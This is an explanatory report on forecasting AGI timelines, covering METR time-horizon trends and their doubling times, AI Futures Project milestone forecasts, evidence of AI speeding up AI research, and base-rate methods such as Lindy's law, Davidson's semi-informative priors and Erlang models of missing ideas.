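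People often misread these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the odds on a particular task can be very different. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

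METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used 228 tasks instead of 170, kept that figure for the whole period but found much faster growth in recent years. The doubling time was 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. With the old tasks, METR had found doubling times of 165 and 109 days. Growth had sped up on both sets of tasks, but the estimated rate depended on which tasks METR included.

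### The update of 20 November 2026

By the spring of 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's results on a new set of tasks, including some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended.

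In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR estimated most of the human times in the new set instead of measuring them. It had already done this for most of its long tasks in January, when it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere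 from about 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, it would have recorded the long tasks as shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

METR also included tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on these. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had already described a wide gap between models' performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, was not surprised by the results.

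Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation task, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Benson-Tilsen and other sceptics would expect present methods to struggle with work like this, and those methods still do. But a method at its limit probably would not move up a grade in a year. METR has too few of these tasks for anyone to work out a doubling time.

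### From a growth rate to a date

If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

The wait until the horizon reaches a target is the doubling time, d, multiplied by the number of doublings needed. To grow from METR's latest figure of about one week to a working year of about 2,000 hours (fifty 40-hour weeks), the horizon has to increase fiftyfold, which takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 doublings.

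| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Wait for a one-year horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the average since 2019) | 3.3-fold | 39.5 months | Early 2030 |
| 3.6 months (the November figure) | 10-fold | 20.3 months | Mid-2028 |

If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the wait changes by 1.2 doubling times, or about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. The choice of rate matters more, changing the wait by 19 months.

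It is harder to say what a one-year horizon would mean. METR's main measurements cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A system with a one-year horizon for programming could therefore have a horizon of only a few hours for another kind of work, in which case it would not be AGI.

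Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, also doubts that very long horizons measure anything. Debugging one failing test is naturally a task for one person, but teams nearly always break a year's work into smaller pieces. If every long project is a collection of short ones, systems that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. If it did work, the important threshold would be much nearer than the table suggests. A 50% horizon of 80 hours is one doubling from a 40-hour working week, though doing such tasks consistently means succeeding much more than half the time.

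### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast milestones in the automation of AI development. One of these, Automated Coder, comes when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The forecasters first choose the time horizon an AI would need to reach this milestone, then estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) would produce that horizon. Finally, they simulate how quickly companies will reach that level of compute, allowing for AI's help along the way.

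The table gives the median dates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In the April report *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for moving their dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, because they had switched to METR's new set of tasks and newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three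 years to one. In a simple exponential forecast, that change removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. Perhaps a third of his shift therefore came from his impression of a model rather than from the trend.

The required horizon is the weakest part of the method. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group therefore added two methods, which extend trends in companies' revenue and in the "coding uplift" described at the start of this report. All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasters became somewhat more confident, although their medians moved only slightly earlier overall.

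The uplift method depends heavily on how much AI speeds up programmers today, which is disputed. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2, which puts the Automated Coder about 21 months away. If his other figures stay the same, the wait would be about 44 months at an uplift of 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study and roughly the lowest value he considers possible. It would be about 13 months at an uplift of 4, which is about what Anthropic's employees reported for themselves in a survey. The forecasters' ranges were also wide. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after April 2030, and Lifland gave the same chance that it would come after October 2070.

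The November forecast concerns a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, defined as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as most people define it, would exist before 2028.

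Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had come out five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

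They then forecast July or September 2027 by extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, and mid-2028 by extending employees' reports of their own uplift. The runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up had a median of February 2027. These forecasts agree fairly well, but that is weak evidence that any of them is right, because most rely on the same recent acceleration at one company. METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3. At the low end, the same calculation gives 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, which would have surprised the forecasters much less.

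### Anthropic's acceleration and Google's lack of one

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR disclosed the removal and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

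Readers of the report drew different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that simply extending a compounding acceleration would put superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepted that AI would soon automate AI research, but did not think this meant progress would keep accelerating. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A twofold speed-up means this bottleneck does not take effect immediately, but it may still do so later. Some of the recent progress also came from reinforcement learning (rewarding models for solving problems), which temporarily made improvement easier.

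By contrast, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, and it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to extra computing and investment.

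AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. If coding takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the other 70% still takes as long as before, so the whole project runs only 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37, times as fast. Anthropic may have automated more of that other 70%. The two companies may also differ less than their reports suggest, since METR's range begins at 1.3 and the estimates use different measures of progress. Google's position has since become less clear. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

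### How earlier trend forecasts turned out

Trend forecasters have been wrong in both directions. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She allowed for a possible speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40.

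In February METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. This was half of Cotra's median forecast, but the horizon had reached that level in weeks, and she had expected it to take months. On 5 March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She did not take the new measurement literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted in Understanding AI, called it "extremely noisy". But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, which left little doubt that it was a large advance.

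METR's November figure of about 40 hours is well above her January median, at the edge of her range, but far below her March guess, with a few weeks of the year left. The comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from the old ones, but it suggests that she adjusted her forecast too little in January and too much in March.

The AI 2027 scenario, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, erred the other way. It described AI progress month by month up to the arrival of superintelligence in late 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its first year with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the results were:

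- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had it there in June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

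The overall figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it fairer to average within each category first. With more data in July, their original method also gave a preliminary estimate of about 75%, and in August the group put the pace at 70–90%.

The end of 2027 was 32 months away when the scenario came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would take 32/0.65 = 49 months and finish in mid-2029, while at 75% they would take 43 months and finish in the autumn of 2028. This error is small compared with those of the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, which took four to ten times as long as predicted when they came true at all. But the forecasters assessed their own work, and they have so far assessed only the easier part, because the scenario's boldest claims concern 2027.

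### Whether the curve will bend

No quantity can grow exponentially forever, so the time horizon must eventually follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. People disagree about whether anyone can tell when that will happen. In February 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and published a sigmoid, predicting that the horizon would soon level off. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, puts this paper first in a mock hall of fame of sigmoids declared too early, because the next model released, Opus 4.6, did not follow the curve. Its measured horizon was more than twice its predecessor's, and by November the horizon had more than tripled from there.

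The failure of one sigmoid does not show that the growth is exponential. Suppose that the horizon has a ceiling K, and call the value it would have without one E. A logistic curve, the standard sigmoid, is then approximately

H = E/(1 + E/K).

The table compares three cases.

| Ceiling | Horizon when the exponential reaches 40 hours | Horizon when the exponential reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
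| None | 40 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 38 hours | 667 hours |
| 200 hours | 33 hours | 182 hours |

Today the three curves differ by less than 20%, while the measured horizon could be wrong by a factor of more than two. The data therefore cannot distinguish between the curves, although their forecasts are completely different. METR chose not to fit a logistic curve partly because small changes in the data produce "wildly different" ceilings. It also says it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Both points are fair, but the table shows that the good fit of an exponential is not evidence against a ceiling of 200 hours.

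Alexander uses other trends to show how badly people predict when a trend will level off. The International Energy Agency predicted in its outlooks year after year that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten, but they kept falling. His example of a trend that did stop is the airspeed record. One kind of engine after another improved, reached its limits and was replaced by a better kind, until the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next step.

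Alexander chose the solar and birth-rate examples because the forecasters were wrong, so, like the famous errors about flight, they don't show how often people make this mistake. The airspeed example is more useful because it shows that a sceptic needs a reason why the next improvement will be impossible or not worth its cost. Alexander likewise thinks anyone who expects the trend to stop should either offer a model of what drives it or fall back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

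*METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly because they had spent so little on it. Once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing, they can expand it only as fast as their total budget, so the post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no sign of this yet. The post's author still had a median of three years to AGI, so expecting a slowdown is compatible with short timelines.

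A different objection is that equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

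Models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up in those years. It cannot explain the pace of later growth. In METR's revised figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months, all beyond the easy stretch. Two models are weak evidence for a rate, but this rate is close to the one METR reported a year later.

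### Benchmarks and real work

The most serious objection is that the trend is real but doesn't describe useful work. METR's main tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. AI companies train their models on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of the time, and that most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which OpenAI had publicly said it was targeting. Solving one or two more of them would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR has since fixed the shortage by adding many long tasks, but it cannot stop companies from training for the skills it tests. In follow-up work, METR also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

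Figures published by OpenAI and Google on how their models do at employees' real tasks suggest that the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. At 80% success, the real-work horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times longer than the real-work ones. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

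Critics have told Naam that the index may be a poor yardstick, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, a model must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. If β is 1 in the formula for METR's curve, this cuts the 80% horizon from a quarter of H to a sixteenth. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls to an eightieth of H, a twentyfold drop that has little to do with the model's ability. Naam's ratios could therefore greatly exaggerate the gap, depending on how many tasks were impossible, which is hard to establish. Yet an employee who hands over a task with a missing file still doesn't get the work done, and a capable colleague would ask for the file.

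Other tests of real work that don't depend on time horizons also show a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system completes a real freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural drawing, to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the test came out. AI performance on work judged by people is therefore improving too, although about five in six projects still fail.

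The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. If the horizon for real work were always 33 times shorter than for METR's tasks, it would reach any given length about 5 doublings (log₂ 33) later, which is 18 months at the present rate. A one-year horizon for real work would then arrive around the start of 2030 instead of mid-2028. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam's comparison suggests, the horizon for real work has a longer doubling time, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast. Four months of figures from OpenAI are too few to estimate that doubling time.

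## How long a missing idea might take, and how that changes a trend forecast

Trend forecasters assume that whatever has been improving AI will keep improving it. Someone who thinks an idea is missing can accept every measurement behind the trend and still reject the forecast, because models might keep getting better at familiar tasks without gaining some ability that AGI needs. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated this in 2025. Demski began by putting the chance of strongly superhuman AI by about 2030 at 50–60%.

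### What each side extrapolates

Benson-Tilsen tried to spell out the argument he kept hearing, which was that AI systems may still do badly at tasks that need real originality, but the next systems will manage those too because the range of tasks AI can do has been growing. "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" he asked. He compared it to seeing carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Engineers had to replace the horses to build far more powerful vehicles.

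Demski agreed that a model that only imitates human writing would level off at around human ability, but he replied that AI companies had already changed their method twice. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings, which can raise a model from what people usually write to the best that people can recognise. In 2024 it added training on problems whose answers a program can check, so the limit became what anyone can test, which may be far above human ability. He expected more changes like these. He also thought AI could help people find the next method sooner once it was good enough at programming and at combining published ideas, even if it did not yet match human creativity.

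Benson-Tilsen thought AI would speed up the research that leads to AGI, but probably not by much more than a factor of two. He thought the necessary ideas were so rare that giving researchers more free time would not help much. He also believed the companies were working on other things, so speeding up their work would not help. He put the chance that their current work would produce AGI by 2030 below 4%. In the comments he gave his overall probability as about 0.5% or 1%.

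Demski compared AI progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam of unknown height. Benson-Tilsen answered that the water came from another dam upstream, which was now fully open. He meant that the recent gains came from distilling human writing, which companies can do only once. Demski expected this water to burst a second dam, because a model that had absorbed all published research would help people combine and test the ideas in it.

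They also disagreed about how much the BabyLM Challenge showed. In the challenge, researchers train small models on roughly as much language as a person learns from, and some of these models have matched GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Demski took this as a sign that LLMs need so much text mainly because companies have had little reason to use less. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. The result shows that the need for data is partly avoidable, but not that a model could match current ones with so little.

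Demski was extrapolating from only two changes of method, but Benson-Tilsen was extrapolating too. He said he believed the necessary ideas are rare because of the history of ideas, and Demski asked why that history should include the great scientific insights but not recent progress in AI. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster through a series of small improvements that don't require genius. Demski and Benson-Tilsen therefore each needed to explain why his own pattern should continue.

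By the end, Demski had dropped to about 30%. The methods had changed about every two years, which left time for only one or two more changes before AI would need to be substantially speeding up research, and he was not sure that would be enough. One reader who shared Benson-Tilsen's doubts said that time horizons above 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. METR's latest figure is about 40 hours, but its tasks are tidier than most real work, so he could reasonably say that no AI has met his condition yet.

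### Lindy's law

Suppose that an idea is missing. The simplest way to estimate the wait uses only the time since the last idea of comparable importance. If that was T years ago, Lindy's law gives

P = t/(T + t)

for the chance that the next one arrives within t years. The formula follows from assuming that we are at a random point in the gap between the two ideas. If the next idea arrives within t years, the T years already gone make up at least T/(T + t) of the whole gap. The chance that a random point falls that late is 1 − T/(T + t), which equals t/(T + t).

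Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids illustrates the rule with two geysers, one that last erupted ten minutes ago and one that last erupted 100,000 years ago. By the formula, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 60/70, or 86%, for the first geyser and about one in 900 million for the second.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the rule to missing ideas. Sceptics usually think the field took its wrong turn with the transformer. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of another idea that big within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. If AGI needs an idea as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, 16 years have passed and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five more. He concludes that even people who think a new paradigm is necessary should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three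 to five years.

The result depends on which past discovery the missing idea most resembles. The table uses Alexander's dates, plus 1956 for the start of AI research.

| Last comparable idea | T in 2026 | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 53% |
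| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 14% |
| The start of AI research, 1956 | 70 | 4% | 13% |

Demski had in mind ideas like those in the top two rows, and Benson-Tilsen's rare insights belong nearer the bottom. A sceptic who thinks nobody has yet had an important idea about general intelligence should use the last row. Lindy's law cannot settle their disagreement, because they would have to agree on the size of the missing idea before choosing T.

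Alexander's nine-year estimate for the next transformer is a median. The formula still leaves a 1% chance that the wait exceeds 891 years, and its average wait is infinite. It can also give a very low probability to a breakthrough that is about to happen. On his dates, a forecaster in 2009 would have counted 42 years since the multi-layer perceptron and given deep learning a 1/43 chance, about 2%, of arriving the next year.

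Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the rule suggests. Ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but the number of researchers has grown very quickly, and AI is beginning to help them. He also doubts that companies would take long to exploit a new idea. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building bigger systems, and the computing power they needed now exists. If present methods stopped improving, he thinks companies would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already knew about.

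That last expectation assumes that someone has already thought of a suitable alternative. If so, the wait for the idea is over and Lindy's law is irrelevant. Otherwise, even a company with plenty of computing power has to wait for someone to think of one.

The rule works best when people know almost nothing else. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien civilisations might send detectable signals, cites the philosopher Toby Ord for the view that this is because many different mechanisms produce the Lindy pattern. When more is known, the rule can be badly wrong. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of the physicist J. Richard Gott's version of the same formula, applies it to the musical *Cats*, which had run on Broadway for 6,263 days by 30 November 1999. Under the formula, *Cats* had a one-in-ten chance of running for another 154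 years. Anyone who knew how long musicals usually last would have put the chance far lower, and the show closed the following September.

The critique also considers the journal *Nature*, which it counts as 123 years old in 1993. Gott's formula gives the journal a 10% chance of lasting another 1,107 years. When the calculation includes a natural time scale for the risk of closing, the chance can fall to 0.2%. AI research has no agreed time scale like this, which is the best justification for using Lindy's law. But forecasters know that far more people and money are going into the search now than in 1967, and the formula leaves that out.

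Alexander also uses the law in favour of the trend. If rapid improvement began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, so the chance that it ends within two more is 2/9, or 22%. Over ten years the chance is 10/17, or 59%. A forecaster who trusts the law in both cases should therefore think that the trend will probably end within ten years, and that an idea as big as the transformer will probably arrive in the same period.

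### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) built a more careful forecast on the same principle for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on how much labour and computing had gone into AI, and on the fact that AGI did not exist yet. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

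Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had illustrated by asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begins by considering every value of that chance equally likely. After N failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2). By Davidson's count, AI researchers had failed 64 times, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was

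65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%, which left a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

He thought this figure was much too high. Before any failures, when N is 0, the rule gives 1/2, which means that someone in 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability. Davidson let the forecaster choose a more sensible starting value, 1/X. In his preferred version, the chance of success within t years after N failures is then

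P = t/(N + X − 1 + t).

This is Lindy's formula with X − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. Laplace's rule adds only one. Davidson's central choice for X was 300, which adds 299 years and gives a probability of 16/(64 + 299 + 16), or about 4%, by 2036.

To choose X, Davidson looked at classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and asked how likely success in the first year would typically be. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, but admitted that the choice was highly subjective. It also affects the answer more than any other part of the method. With 1/100, the chance by 2036 is about 9%.

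He then counted trials in two other ways. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, his central estimate for 2036 rises to 8%. If it is a similar increase in computing, the estimate rises to 15%. Both are higher because he expected research and computing to grow quickly. He gave each of the three ways of counting a weight of 30%, and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

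Critics have objected to the idea of repeated trials. One objection, in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is that the rule treats years as independent, although improving technology should make success more likely in later years. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, said that a "first trial" of AGI research has no definite meaning and called the approach useless. The unit of time is also arbitrary, since Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year if a trial is a year, but in the first month if a trial is a month. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction. For an event that has never happened, the corrected rule can reduce to t/(T + t), which is Lindy's law again.

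Davidson anticipated some of this and argued that the method can be useful even if AI research is not really a series of trials. He presented the result as a starting point for forecasters to update. A forecaster who starts at 8% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11.5 to reach even odds. That is strong evidence, but METR's measurements and the mathematics of 2026 could plausibly provide it.

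Without that updating, the method gives odd results. If each calendar year counts as one attempt, researchers had failed 70 times by the end of 2026. With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 10/(70 + 299 + 10), or 2.6%, compared with 4% when Davidson wrote. The estimate fell during five years in which AI came to write most of the leading companies' code, because the formula takes into account only that AGI has not arrived.

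### Several ideas in sequence

Lindy's law and Davidson's main method both treat the arrival of AGI as a single event. If it needs several ideas, and researchers have to find them in order, the Erlang distribution that Benson-Tilsen suggested is more suitable. Suppose that each idea takes τ years on average and that discoveries come at random at this steady rate. In t years, researchers can expect to find x = t/τ ideas. The chance that they find at least n is

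P = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(n−1)/(n−1)!).

The terms in brackets, multiplied by e^(−x), are the chances that they have found exactly none, one, two and so on up to n − 1. The formula subtracts these chances to leave the chance that they have found at least n.

If each idea takes nine years on average, x is 10/9, or about 1.11, for a ten-year period. The chance of finding at least one idea in that time is 1 − 0.329, or about 67%. The chance of finding at least three is 1 − 0.329 × (1 + 1.11 + 0.62), or about 10%. Doubling the pace of research doubles x.

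| Missing ideas | Within 10 years, at nine years each | At double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 30% | 65% |
| 3 | 10% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 7% |

The Erlang calculation gives 67% for one idea, and Lindy's law gives 53% for the transformer row, although both start from nine years. The Erlang figure is higher because it assumes that forecasters know the average wait, while Lindy's law allows for the possibility that the past nine years were an unusually small part of a very long wait.

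Benson-Tilsen thought a doubling was roughly the largest speed-up AI was likely to bring. Even that could raise the chance of finding three ideas in ten years from 10% to 38%. He would answer that the speed-up has to apply to the search for these particular ideas. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before does not show that anyone there is finding them faster.

The figure of nine years per idea is also only an assumption, based on the time since the transformer. The chance of finding three ideas within ten years is 88% at two years per idea, which is the interval between the changes of method that impressed Demski. It falls to about 0.2% at 43 years per idea, the gap between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning on Alexander's list.

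The forecast also depends on whether the ideas have to come in order. If three separate groups could each look for one idea at the same time, with a 67% chance of finding it, the chance that all three succeed would be 0.67³, or 30%, instead of 10%. Benson-Tilsen's view that many ideas depend on earlier ones supports the lower figure. Davidson tried both assumptions in his framework and got similar figures for 2036, because he didn't assume how many steps researchers had already completed.

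Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, so a forecaster should average over several values. Someone who thinks one, two and three are equally likely gets (67% + 30% + 10%)/3, or about 36%. Most of this comes from the chance that only one idea is missing. Benson-Tilsen wanted to average this way and then stretch or compress the result to account for how many people will do original AI research, which he said he had no idea how to predict.

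In 2023 he gave a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075, based on judgement rather than this kind of calculation. If three ideas were missing and each took an average of about 19 years, the median would be near 2075 and the chance of AGI in the first 12 or 13 years would be about 3%. Two missing ideas averaging 31 years each would give the same median and about a 6% chance. Both fit his forecast, so we can't infer from it alone how much he thinks is missing. He later commented that he still basically thought all of it, and his much lower figure for 2030 is consistent with that because it covers a shorter period. He made these forecasts before the mathematical results of 2026.

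### From an obscure paper to AGI

Even after someone publishes a new idea, developing it into AGI would take time. In 2025, Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at less than 0.1%, and argued that even if someone soon discovered a successor to LLMs, it was extremely unlikely to become AGI in that time. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who also doubts that LLMs will become AGI, disagreed.

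Byrnes asked Bouchard to imagine hearing in 2018 what LLMs would do by 2025. In 2018, LLMs were the subject of one or two papers that hardly anyone took seriously, and the best AI systems could not pass a school science test for thirteen-year-olds. Seven years later, LLMs could pass doctoral examinations in many subjects and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who heard that prediction then would have called it extremely unlikely. Byrnes added that a new method would start with advantages LLMs had lacked, such as far more computing power, better software and many more experts in running large systems.

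Bouchard replied that seven years had not been enough, because LLMs were still not AGI. People who expected them to get there soon generally thought it would take another two to seven years, or 9 to 14 years in total. Bouchard also gave slower examples. About 40 years passed between the invention of backpropagation and the breakthrough in image recognition that made deep learning famous. LeCun published his plan for human-level AI in 2022, and two years later still expected it to take at least a decade. Unfashionable ideas also struggle to get funding, and Bouchard doubted that software designed for deep learning would help with a different kind of method.

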